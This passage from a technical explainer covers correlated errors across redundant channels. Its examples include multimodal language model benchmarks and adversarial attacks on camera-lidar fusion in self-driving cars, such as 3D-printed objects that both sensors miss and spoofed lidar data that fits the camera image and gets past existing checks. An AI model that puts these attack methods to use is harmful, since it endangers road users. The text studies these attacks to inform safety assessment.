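In real systems, the correlation between channels is seldom known, and it can't be determined from the reports alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the reports can give the correct confidence both when the second report is a copy of the first and when it is independent. If two matching reports are each right 90 per cent of the time, the correct confidence is 90 per cent when the second is a copy and 98.8 per cent when it is independent. A system that always reported 94.4 per cent would be off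 by 4.4 percentage points in either case.

Some models don't account for a shared source even when they are told about it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), Microsoft's phi4 and Google's Gemini Pro tended to answer "Unsure" after reading one news report and "True" after also reading copies of it. Phi4 and Llama 3.2 also ignored a note saying that the reports shared a source.

Both of those studies used text alone. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tested four small open models on pictures combined with text and found that they roughly add up the evidence from each input, as if the two were independent. A formula with one fixed weight per input explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variation in three models' preferences and 69 per cent in the fourth's. Letting the effect of one input depend on the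 other barely improved the fit. The experiment covered only inputs that conflict. If the models use the same rule when a caption is based on the picture beside it, they count the picture twice, unless their weights are low enough to compensate.

### OMD-Bench

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tested what happens as video, sound and text stop agreeing. Their test, OMD-Bench, uses 27 things, such as a barking dog or a ticking clock, that people identified from video, sound or text alone 93 to 95 per cent of the time. The model has to recognise the thing and recall a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. It chooses between the right answer, three wrong ones and an option to abstain.

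All three inputs initially showed the same thing. The researchers then replaced them with material about something else, in all eight combinations from none to all three. With 255 questions and two versions of the material (real recordings and AI-generated ones), this gave 4,080 test cases.

The models tested were Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 2.6, VITA-1.5, Uni-MoE-2, Phi-4 and VideoLLaMA2. They date from 2024 and 2025 and are several generations behind current models. GPT-4o-mini received the sound only as a written description by a related model, so one of its three channels was derived.

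The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models on the AI-generated material when they answered directly. The real recordings gave similar results.

| Inputs replaced | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| Sound | 89.3% |
| Video | 83.9% |
| Text | 70.5% |
| Video and sound | 79.6% |
| Sound and text | 68.7% |
| Video and text | 36.4% |
| All three | 52.6% |

Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, although the video and the sound still agreed on the right answer. Replacing the video lowered it by 6.1 points, and replacing the sound lowered it by 0.7. When all three inputs were false, the correct response was nearly always to abstain. Human annotators abstained in about 98 per cent of these cases, and no model abstained nearly as often. The next table covers only these cases. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, which was not available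 for two of the models.

| Model | Abstained, direct answer | Confidence, direct answer | Abstained, step by step | Confidence, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 81% | – | 51% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 96% | 42% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 64% | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 63% | – | 40% | – |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 61% | 94% | 69% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60% | 97% | 56% | 98% |
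| VITA-1.5 | 44% | 76% | 45% | 64% |
| Uni-MoE-2 | 43% | 68% | 50% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 72% | 23% | 100% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 15% | 73% | 13% | 99% |

With the real recordings included, average confidence when all three inputs were replaced ranged from about 60 to 100 per cent. This figure includes confidence in abstaining, which was usually correct, so high confidence alone isn't a fault. The problem is that confidence exceeded accuracy. For direct answers, the gap ranged from 15 points for Qwen3-Omni Instruct to 57 for VideoLLaMA2.

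Asking the models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 90.0 to 91.8 per cent with intact inputs and from 61.6 to 65.7 per cent with two inputs replaced. With all three replaced, it lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 45.8 per cent. It also pushed most models' confidence close to 100 per cent. This may be another case of double counting, because once a model has written an argument for option C, the probability that it selects C mostly measures whether it repeats its own conclusion.

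Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning brought eight of the ten models closer to human abstention. The improvement was at most 1.6 points on their scale for the AI-generated material, and it came largely from models abstaining less often when one or two inputs were replaced. When all three were replaced, six of the ten models also abstained less often than they had without step-by-step reasoning, which is more dangerous.

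The human standard is also doubtful for cases with two replaced inputs. If the video shows a dog, the sound is a bell and the text describes a guitar, each input supports a different answer. The annotators were supposed to abstain when the evidence was tied, but they did so in at most 4 per cent of these cases, probably because of the list of options. If the list includes the answer for the dog but not those for the bell or the guitar, a person can find it by elimination. When the researchers removed the options for the two Qwen3-Omni models, accuracy with two inputs replaced fell from about 66 to about 6 per cent. In most of these cases, the benchmark counts abstaining as a mistake, and Gemini 2.0 abstained 44 per cent of the time. In a safety system, abstaining would often be the right response when three channels give three different readings.

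A more serious limitation is that the researchers drew each replacement independently from the 26 other things. Two false inputs therefore show the same thing only one time in 26, or in about 59 of the 1,530 cases with two inputs replaced. When all three are false, at least two match about one time in nine. A simple rule that answers when two inputs agree and otherwise abstains would rarely give a wrong answer based on matching false inputs in this test.

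Correlated corruption would be harder. If the video and the text both showed the same wrong animal, that rule would fail every time, just as the comparison of three vanes did when two had frozen at similar angles. The labelling would also have to change, because two matching false inputs currently outweigh the true one, and a model that followed them would be marked correct if their answer was among the options. OMD-Bench is useful for testing whether models detect disagreement, but it can't measure whether they are overconfident when false inputs agree.

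### Disagreement and doubt as warnings

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) compares several ways of getting models to abstain when the evidence is conflicting or insufficient. The researchers altered questions about science diagrams and long documents so that about half had no justified answer, for example by hiding part of a picture or adding a caption that contradicted a chart. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Right" is the share of answerable questions it answered correctly, and "declined" is the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstained.

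| Method | Science: right | Science: declined | Documents: right | Documents: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 61% | 1% | 67% | 17% |
| Prompt with penalties for wrong answers | 60% | 42% | 65% | 71% |
| Abstain below a set level of stated confidence | 61% | 6% | 60% | 77% |
| Reason first about whether the evidence is sufficient | 64% | 63% | 46% | 83% |
| Answer ten times, abstain without a majority | 49% | 17% | 41% | 69% |
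| Second agent checks the answer | 38% | 83% | 46% | 85% |

Penalties in the prompt made the model abstain much more often and lost few correct answers, so it could evidently recognise some of the problems but didn't act on them by default. Stated confidence was useful for documents but nearly useless for science diagrams, even though the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same questions. Having the model answer ten times worked poorly, probably because it repeated its mistakes. The second agent caught most unanswerable questions but also rejected many good answers. No system exceeded 65 per cent on both measures with any of the models and methods tested, which also included GPT-5 and Qwen 2.5.

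Contradictions were the hardest document problem. With penalties and step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 86 per cent of questions with missing evidence, but on only 38 per cent of those with contradictory evidence. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models notice an obvious gap, but try to recover an answer when the evidence is present but faulty. This result gives little reason to expect a model to report a conflict between its channels without further training.

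Another approach gets a separate answer from each input and compares these with the joint answer. *CAD* (2026) reports such a test of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with 800 questions about sound and video. When both separate answers were right, the joint answer was wrong 4.5 per cent of the time. When both were wrong, the joint answer was right 8.7 per cent of the time. A joint answer that differs from two matching answers can therefore be either right or wrong. If both separate answers were right on 80 per cent of questions and shared the same mistake on 5 per cent, always replacing the joint answer with the matching one would correct 3.6 per cent of all answers and make about 0.4 per cent wrong. The advantage would shrink if shared mistakes were more common.

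A system can also check whether the picture influences the answer. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes a method that blurs the picture and measures how much the model's response changes. If it barely changes, the model may have been guessing. Each signal is judged by the probability that it rates a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one set of 300 questions, the model's own token probabilities scored 0.50 and a combination of two blur tests scored 0.68. On another set, the probabilities scored 0.71 and the blur tests 0.58. Across six models on that second set, one blur measure was almost uncorrelated with stated confidence, so combining the two could catch errors that either alone would miss.

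Confidence signals taken from the same answer can contradict each other. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) found that multimodal models sometimes assign a high probability to an answer while stating low confidence in words, and proposed combining the two signals. Changing the prompt alone was not enough to make the models well calibrated.

The most direct warning of a conflict between channels may come from inside the network. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) examined three small open models and found internal activity that predicts when their answers will differ between input types. Most of this activity lay outside the part of the representation tied to the answer. A separate monitor could therefore detect some conflicts that don't show in the answer, but it would need access to that activity, which companies that sell models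 through an online service usually don't provide.

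## Attacks that reach several channels

A measured error correlation describes how often two channels fail together in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for a rare case in which both fail and create it deliberately. Suppose a car's camera and lidar channels each miss one object in a thousand, independently except that both always miss one unusual shape. If that shape occurs naturally once in a billion encounters, joint misses rise from about 1,000 to 1,001 in a billion, and the error correlation ρ rises from zero to about one in a million. No road test could detect such a small correlation. But if an attacker leaves an object of that shape in the road, every car with those two channels will miss it.

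In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, an attacker overrides the natural frequencies of the inputs. The risk then depends on the worst input the attacker can find and physically produce, and a low correlation between channel failures does not usefully limit that risk.

### One object that hides from two sensors

Security researchers had widely recommended fusion as a defence because they assumed an attacker couldn't reach every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that a single physical object can reach both a camera and a lidar. They formed four camera-lidar pairs from the detection networks in Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. Both systems run the camera and lidar networks separately and merge the results by fixed rules.

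The researchers used a computer search to slightly alter the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, then inserted each object into 100 recorded road scenes. They counted an attack as successful only when both networks missed the object, because no merging rule can recover an object that neither network detects. The cone and the bench escaped detection in every scene, and the toy car in 91 to 97 per cent of scenes, depending on the pair of networks. Random changes of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 per cent of scenes. Such changes roughly approximate ordinary wear, so natural failures would have been a very poor guide to deliberate ones.

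Cao and colleagues also 3D-printed some of the objects. A lidar network using data from a real car detected an ordinary box in 84 of 99 frames and an altered one in 1 of 108. On a miniature road with a real camera and lidar, both networks missed a small altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone every time.

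These rates are out of date because the networks are from 2021 or earlier. The attackers also had full knowledge of the networks, although shapes designed for one pair of networks still worked on the others about 75 per cent of the time. The study didn't test networks that learn to fuse the sensors' data, or put a full-size object in front of a self-driving car with both sensors running. Still, this one counterexample refutes the assumption that nobody can attack all the sources together.

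Simple defences helped only partly. Smoothing the inputs reduced the attack's success rate to 66 per cent for the cone, and retraining one camera network on altered objects reduced it to 69 per cent for the bench. Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might make the attack harder, but warned that an object's shape affects radar echoes too. A later study attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

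### False data that matches the picture

An attacker may need to tamper with only one sensor to fool a system that uses two. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) added false lidar data, which an outside laser can produce, and left the camera alone. They tested eight detection systems, three that use only lidar and five that combine it with a camera.

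Fusion worked well against crude attacks, in which the false data was chosen without regard to the picture. These attacks succeeded less than about 5 per cent of the time against three of the four fusion networks in that test. The fourth did worse, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack.

When the false lidar data agreed with the camera image, however, all eight systems were vulnerable. A single camera image doesn't show distance directly, so lidar data can put an object at the wrong distance and still match the image. For nearly every vehicle 15 to 40 metres away, at least one version of the attack created a false object. This standard favours the attacker, because the researchers simulated more than 75 million attacks and an attacker on the road may not know which version will work.

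Hallyburton and colleagues then tested three existing checks, which look for physically odd lidar data, such as laser pulses that seem to pass through a solid object. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the attacks passed one check, and about 90 per cent passed another. With the fusion networks, the third check let through 58 to 91 per cent and also rejected at least 64 per cent of real objects, which would make it unusable. The researchers didn't test a fourth defence, LIFE, which compares the lidar with the camera. They argued that it would fail because the false data is consistent with the camera image, and LIFE's developers had acknowledged a similar weakness.

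Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into both the camera and the lidar data. The software accepted them in 85.5 per cent of 400 recorded scenes. This is weak evidence about fusion because the detector they name, PointPillars, is a lidar-only design in the classification by Hallyburton and colleagues, so the false lidar object may have been enough by itself. They also took the false objects from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, which a good detector should detect.

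### How far the tests have gone

Most research on sensor attacks still leaves fusion out. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers in a "systematisation of knowledge" (SoK) and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system with fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in another SoK, counted 7 studies of fusion among 48, and only a few of the 7 attacked several sensors at once. They also found that researchers often recommend fusion as a remedy for single-sensor attacks without testing whether it works.

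An October 2026 test suggests that a second sensor can fail to protect a system even when the attack leaves that sensor untouched. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked five networks that combine camera and radar. Moderate damage to the camera image, mostly blur, severely harmed both object detection and distance estimates. Attacks on the radar did much less harm. The researchers attribute this to the networks' heavy reliance on the camera, which provides far denser data. The networks withstand radar attacks partly because they rely so little on radar, so the radar can't serve as a backup when someone attacks the camera.

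| Study | Sensors attacked | Fusion tested | Closest approach to a real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Camera and lidar together | Late, by fixed rules | Printed objects with real sensors; crashes in a simulator |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | Lidar only | Five designs, from shared networks to late fusion | Laser aimed at a stationary lidar; braking in a simulator |
| Khan and Hasan | Camera and lidar together | Described as early, but with a lidar-only detector | Recorded scenes |
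| Zhou, Wu and colleagues | Camera or radar, one at a time | Five intermediate and late designs | Recorded scenes |

The rest of a car's software strongly affects how often an attack on one sensor changes the car's behavior, so a single rate would mean little. Tracking software usually waits for an object to persist, so a false object that appears in one frame may never affect the brakes. Zhang and colleagues add that objects close to the car, which matter most for braking, are the hardest to fake. They also give the example of Apollo, which doesn't predict the path of a stationary object, so an attack designed to make a parked car seem about to pull out would achieve nothing.

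Later stages can also make an error worse. If a false car persists at a medium distance, the software may predict that it will cross the road ahead and brake for it. In a small demonstration with recorded data, Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar by one second but left all the sensor readings unaltered, and a fusion network missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

Published research has rarely tested attacks on production cars. Khan and colleagues explain that academics seldom have access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles, and that road experiments need closed tracks, safety drivers and specially equipped cars. Only 15 of the 48 studies they cover included any real-world test, and such tests can be limited. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which used mirrors to mislead a lidar, tested only at low speed in clear, dry weather and didn't try its proposed defences in a working driving system.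 This evidence doesn't establish whether such attacks would fool a current robotaxi.

### Forged video calls

People who judge a caller by face and voice have a similar problem. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters after a video call. The other people on the call looked and sounded like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, but Hong Kong police said they were all fake. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier message about a secret transaction, but the call removed those doubts. The message, faces, voices and presence of several colleagues seemed to confirm one another, but the same fraudsters had produced them all. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with head office, a channel the fraudsters didn't control.

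A match between lips and voice is useful evidence that a video call is genuine only if forgers find it hard to produce. Suppose the two match in 99 per cent of genuine calls and 20 per cent of forged ones. A match then multiplies the odds that a call is genuine by about five. If forgers switch to software that generates lip movements from the voice, and 95 per cent of forged calls match, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.04.

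Automatic detectors can be much less reliable on new forgeries than on familiar ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on recordings that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well they separate forged from genuine recordings, the detectors scored 50 per cent lower for video and 48 per cent lower for audio than on older test sets. Commercial video detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Both forgeries and detectors have changed since, so these figures are better evidence of how quickly a detector can go out of date than of how well today's detectors work.

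### Whether extra channels raise the attacker's cost

Defenders of extra channels can reply that the channels only need to make an attack too difficult to be worthwhile. If the channels vote, so that a car brakes when at least k of its n channels detect an obstacle, an attacker has to mislead k channels to fake an obstacle and n − k + 1 channels to hide a real one. With three channels and a majority vote, each attack requires misleading two. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so an extra channel makes one of the attacks harder, and the designer chooses which.

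This reply is convincing for unsophisticated attackers, as the failure of crude false lidar data shows. It is weaker when one action misleads several channels, as a single printed cone can mislead two. Counting the channels an attacker must mislead also doesn't apply to a network that fuses its inputs before reaching a judgement, because a well-chosen change to one sensor's input may be enough to mislead the whole network.

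An attacker also has to do much of the work only once. With a copy of the driving software, an attacker can test attacks in private until one works, and that attack will probably work on other cars with the same software. Extra channels probably help most when an attacker needs different equipment for each and has to aim all of it at a moving car at the same time.

### Checking channels against each other

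A consistency check compares channels and treats a mismatch as a sign of a fault or an attack. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers seldom control false signals precisely or sustain them for long, so comparisons across space and time can expose many of these signals. But a check can't detect an attack that keeps all the compared data consistent.

Attackers can also target the check itself. One of the three lidar checks rejects an object if too many laser pulses seem to pass through it. Hallyburton and colleagues found that false data could make this check reject a real vehicle about 40 per cent of the time at 50 metres. The attacker would be deliberately causing the kind of failure that happened by accident on the Bilbao flight, when the comparison logic rejected the healthy sensor. Slowing down after a mismatch is therefore safer than deleting the object. However, it lets an attacker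 stop the car at will, which is a nuisance in a side street and dangerous on a motorway.

Some researchers instead want certified defences, which prove mathematically that the output won't change as long as an attacker alters no more than a set amount of the input. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists one, MMCert, for models with several inputs. The guarantee's usefulness depends on how realistic that limit is, because an attacker who leaves a printed object in the road can exceed it.

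Checks are more promising when they use a measurement that the attack can't easily reach. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) studied vehicles that work out their position by matching successive lidar scans, a method that false lidar data can disrupt. Comparing the result with data from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation, accurately detected the attacks and reduced the position error. A laser aimed at the lidar doesn't affect the inertial sensors. Sound or electromagnetic interference can, but only at close range and with precise alignment, according to Zhang and colleagues. Because inertial sensors measure only the vehicle's own motion, they can't expose a false pedestrian.

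## Whether low correlation can be shown before deployment

The safety case for redundant channels depends on their errors being nearly uncorrelated. The most direct test is to run the channels together long enough that joint failures would have appeared if their errors were correlated, which for a driverless car takes an enormous amount of driving.

### Testing for rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it completes N trials without failing is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−Np) when p is small. This chance drops below 5 per cent once Np exceeds 3, so engineers who see no failures in 3/p trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7/p trials for the same confidence.

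The rule applies even to a neural network that always gives the same output for the same input, because the inputs vary. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a trained model's failure probability as the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs. The test must therefore contain situations in the same proportions that the system will meet in use.

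Gottschalk and colleagues applied the rule to driving in Germany, where there was about one road death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. In their most favourable case, an automated car must be ten times safer than that, and faulty perception may cause half of the remaining deaths. The limit for perception is then one fatal failure per 5 billion kilometres, which would take 15 billion failure-free kilometres to show. At one labelled frame every ten metres, the test would need 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them at five minutes per frame on the German minimum wage would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. Counting injuries instead of deaths would make the test roughly a hundred times smaller, while the least favourable assumptions would make it about 15,000 times larger.

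Redundancy seems to solve the problem of testing for very rare failures. If two independent channels must both fail to cause a death, and the target is a death rate of p per kilometre, each channel can have a failure rate of √p. When p is one in 5 billion, √p is about one in 71,000. To be 95 per cent confident in both channels, testers need slightly more confidence in each, so they have to test each one over about 261,000 kilometres without a failure. The two tests together require 52 million frames.

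| Design | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|
| Tested directly as one system | 1.5 trillion |
| Two channels, independent | 52 million |
| Three channels, independent | 1.5 million |
| Two channels, correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Three channels, correlation of 0.01 | 5 billion |

If the error correlation ρ is 0.01, each channel's failure rate can be at most about 100 times the rate allowed for the whole system, and most of the saving disappears.

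The figures for independent channels also depend on what counts as failing together. The figure of 52 million frames is based on counting two failures as joint if they happen in the same kilometre. If they had to happen in the same frame, about 5 million frames would be enough. The longer window is safer, because a camera blinded by the sun usually stays blinded for more than one frame.

### Proving that the correlation is low

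For two channels, the large saving requires a ρ no higher than about √p, which is 0.000014 here. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N paired observations has a typical error of about 1/√N. To be 95 per cent confident that ρ is below √p, testers need 1.645/√N to be smaller than √p, which means

N > 2.7/p

Showing directly that all channels fail together at a rate below p, with 95% confidence, takes about 3/p independent trials with no joint failure. Multiplying the channels' separate failure rates requires fewer trials, but it gives a valid estimate only if the failures are close to independent, and showing that they are takes about as much data as the direct test.

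This calculation is rough for such rare events, but counting joint failures gives a similar answer. By the earlier formula, if each channel fails with probability √p and ρ is also √p, both fail with probability about 2p. Ruling out a higher rate takes 3/(2p) trials without a joint failure, which is still half as many as the direct test. The number of trials stays large because the joint failure rate is the system's failure rate. Testing the channels separately, on different roads, gives no information about that rate.

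In the earlier Mobileye example, each of the two subsystems fails once in 10,000 hours, and the target for the pair is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. About 37,000 failure-free hours per subsystem would confirm the individual rates, which fits the "tens of thousands" on the company's web page. But confirming directly that the pair meets its target would take 30 million hours, or 34 years for a hundred cars driving day and night.

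### The same problem in aircraft software

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument for separately written programs thirty years earlier in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). They considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

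Suppose instead that three programs vote once a second, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the vote fails about once in 90 million hours. Without knowing how the failures overlap, Butler and Finelli can only place the hourly failure probability between zero and about one in a hundred. Engineers have to measure joint failures directly to narrow that range.

A long test with no joint failures does not show that two programs fail independently. In one example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The true rate of joint failures is once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for a hundred years would have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about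 1,000.

Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute the claim that programs fail independently, but can never establish it for very reliable software. A general model of joint failures wouldn't help, because checking it would require testing many sets of programs, each for more than 100,000 years.

The arithmetic still holds, but carmakers have far more copies to test than aircraft makers do. A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate 30 million hours in a month. If the cars already carry the sensors, a company could run new software in the background while people drive. The harder problem would then be recognising joint misses, because when every sensor misses an object, the recordings show only an empty road.

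### Adding prior knowledge

A system that passes a test at the 95 per cent confidence level may have less than a 95 per cent chance of meeting its target. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which only a fifth of the systems tested meet the target. If half of those pass, along with 5 per cent of the rest, nearly 30 per cent of the systems that pass don't meet the target.

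One proposed Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For a sensor allowed one dangerous error per 10 million hours, it requires 19.2 million error-free hours, compared with 30 million under the 3/p rule. The difference comes entirely from the starting distribution, and another common choice gives 30 million.

Redundancy reduces the required testing more. If three identical sensors vote by majority and their errors are independent, 40 hours of testing are enough for the same target. With a ρ of 0.0001, about 5,900 hours are needed. The 40-hour figure is based on counting two errors as joint only if they fall in the same twentieth of a second. If each sensor could stay wrong for a minute, and errors in the same minute counted as joint, the same calculation would give about 1,400 hours.

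The method assumes the correlation ρ is known. Berk and colleagues concede that showing that ρ is low will probably require a larger test. An engineer could give ρ a prior distribution too, but until the test was long enough to reveal joint failures, the result would mostly reflect that prior.

The weather during the test also has to match the weather in which the system will be used. The sensors may be most likely to fail together in snow, but in an example region where it snows 5 per cent of the time, a 5,900-hour test would include only about 300 hours of snow.

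### Comparing sensors without ground truth

Using fleet data would take much less work if nobody had to establish what was really on the road. A 2018 German paper by Berk and colleagues describes a method that doesn't require this. The method treats the presence of an object as unknown and estimates the error rates that best explain how often each combination of sensors reports one. In a simulation where the researchers knew the truth, it recovered the sensors' error rates.

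In a simplified example, the camera and lidar disagree 3 times in every 1,000 scenes, the camera and radar 5 times, and the lidar and radar 6 times. If errors are rare and independent, each pair's disagreements are roughly the sum of the two sensors' errors. The camera must therefore make (3 + 5 − 6)/2 = 1 error, the lidar 2 and the radar 4. The other rows of the table show the results when sensors also share one error per 1,000 scenes.

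| Shared errors | Disagreements (camera–lidar, camera–radar, lidar–radar) | Estimated errors (camera, lidar, radar) | True errors (camera, lidar, radar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| All three sensors share one | 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Camera and lidar share one | 3, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |

If all three sensors share an error, they don't disagree, so the method can't detect it. If only the camera and lidar share an error, the method attributes it to the radar, much as the Airbus computers rejected the working vane.

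The full method can include correlation between the sensors. Berk and colleagues write that it finds the correct error rates if its model of the dependence is adequate. But the recordings can't confirm that the model is adequate for errors that leave no trace in them. People could check a random sample against a better sensor, but finding no joint misses in 100,000 scenes would show only that joint misses occur in fewer than 3 in 100,000.

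### Ruling out causes one at a time

Engineers can also argue for low correlation from how the channels are built. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that the hardware of redundant computers breaks down independently if the computers have separate housings and power supplies, and are electrically isolated and shielded. They don't accept the same assumption for design errors, which come from human reasoning.

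A car developer could show that no single fuse cuts off both the camera and the lidar, and that different people labelled the training data for each. These checks cost far less than driving billions of kilometres, and they can prevent joint failures as well as count them. However, they can't produce a value for ρ, because they cover only the causes somebody has thought of.

Simulation has a similar limit. It can produce any number of snowstorms, but Berk and colleagues point out that its designers must already know which effects matter and show that they have modelled them realistically.

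Aviation uses both numbers and arguments. Pai explains that hardware has to meet numerical limits on failure, while software has to go through a development process that gets stricter as the potential consequences of an error get worse. Components that use machine learning will probably have to do both.

Pai's example is a camera network that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. The network is a backup for pilots who are already looking for the signs, so it can fail as often as twice in 10,000 flights. Testers could confirm that rate with about 15,000 flights without a failure. But the rate is acceptable only if the pilots see the signs that the network misses, and fog makes signs harder for both to see.

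### What the car standards ask

ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It lets a developer divide a strict safety requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a less strict level, provided they are sufficiently independent. To support the claim of independence, the developer analyses dependent failures, looking for single causes that could disable several elements, such as a shared power supply, and for ways one element's failure could spread to another. The developer must then remove or control them. This is a structured argument of the kind described above, and the standard sets no maximum for ρ.

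A camera can fail to detect a pedestrian in fog without being faulty. Berk and colleagues note that ISO 26262 doesn't cover such shortcomings in perception, and that its methods are hard to extend to them because nobody can specify the correct behaviour for every situation. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Developers following it identify the conditions that trigger such hazards and look for hazardous situations they don't yet know about.

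Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to the first standard and environmental effects to the second. Some joint failures involve both kinds of cause. If a cracked camera lens lets in moisture while fog weakens the lidar, a team that analyses only malfunctions may consider the lidar a sound backup, and a team that analyses only weather may assume the lens is intact. Developers have to examine the two causes together to find this failure.

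### Rules on sensors

According to Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types*, the bill would set up a three-year pilot programme for driverless vehicles. Each vehicle would need "a camera system and two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail. The state senate's transportation committee adopted a revised version on 11 May and sent it to the budget committee, where it remained when Nowell wrote. OECD's *New Jersey Bill Threatens Tesla Robotaxi Deployment Over Sensor Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary from July, mentions similar legislation pending in New York.

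The sensor clause in New Jersey's robotaxi bill names only the camera, though Popa (2026), in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*, presents the bill as a lidar requirement. The clause sensibly describes what the other sensors must be able to do, but it is less clear about whether a working camera blinded by glare counts as a camera failure. A car could also carry three kinds of sensor and feed them all into one flawed network.

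The bill's road test would provide little evidence about rare failures. Companies would need at least 50,000 crash-free miles of supervised driving, according to DeMattia's *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech*. At an average of 25 mph, that is 2,000 hours. If human drivers crash once in 50,000 hours, as Mobileye's Shashua estimates, a system that crashed ten times as often would still pass about two times in three. The supervisors would probably prevent some crashes, making the test even easier to pass.

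Some international rules set performance requirements without prescribing sensor types. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h and required the sensors to detect at least 46 metres ahead. It states that a single perception malfunction should not cause a hazardous event. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This matches the target in Berk and colleagues' 2017 example, so showing that a system meets it by direct testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a death.

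In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues criticised a German law for specifying sensing equipment but no minimum performance for the AI that interprets the data. They saw similar problems in a US federal framework proposed in 2020. A numerical target avoids that criticism, but regulators then have to decide what evidence to accept when a direct test would take too long.

### Multimodal language models

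The published language model tests described earlier are much too small to show that joint failures are rare. OMD-Bench has 4,080 cases, so a perfect score would show only that a model's error rate is below about one in 1,360. Even that overstates what the test can show, because the cases are 16 versions of each of 255 questions.

Current models make mistakes much more often than this, so the correlation between their errors is easier to measure. A developer could give a model 4,000 different questions, each as typed text and as a picture, and estimate ρ to within a few hundredths. However, the estimate would apply only to questions like those in the test.

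Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers this a fundamental obstacle. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that evaluating its risk is intractable unless the developer specifies the conditions in which it is meant to work. Khlaaf also objects to borrowing methods from hardware safety, because software fails through design flaws while hardware parts fail at random. Pai's definition partly answers this objection, since even a fixed flaw produces a measurable failure rate if the mix of inputs is known. But nobody knows that mix in advance for a chatbot open to any question.

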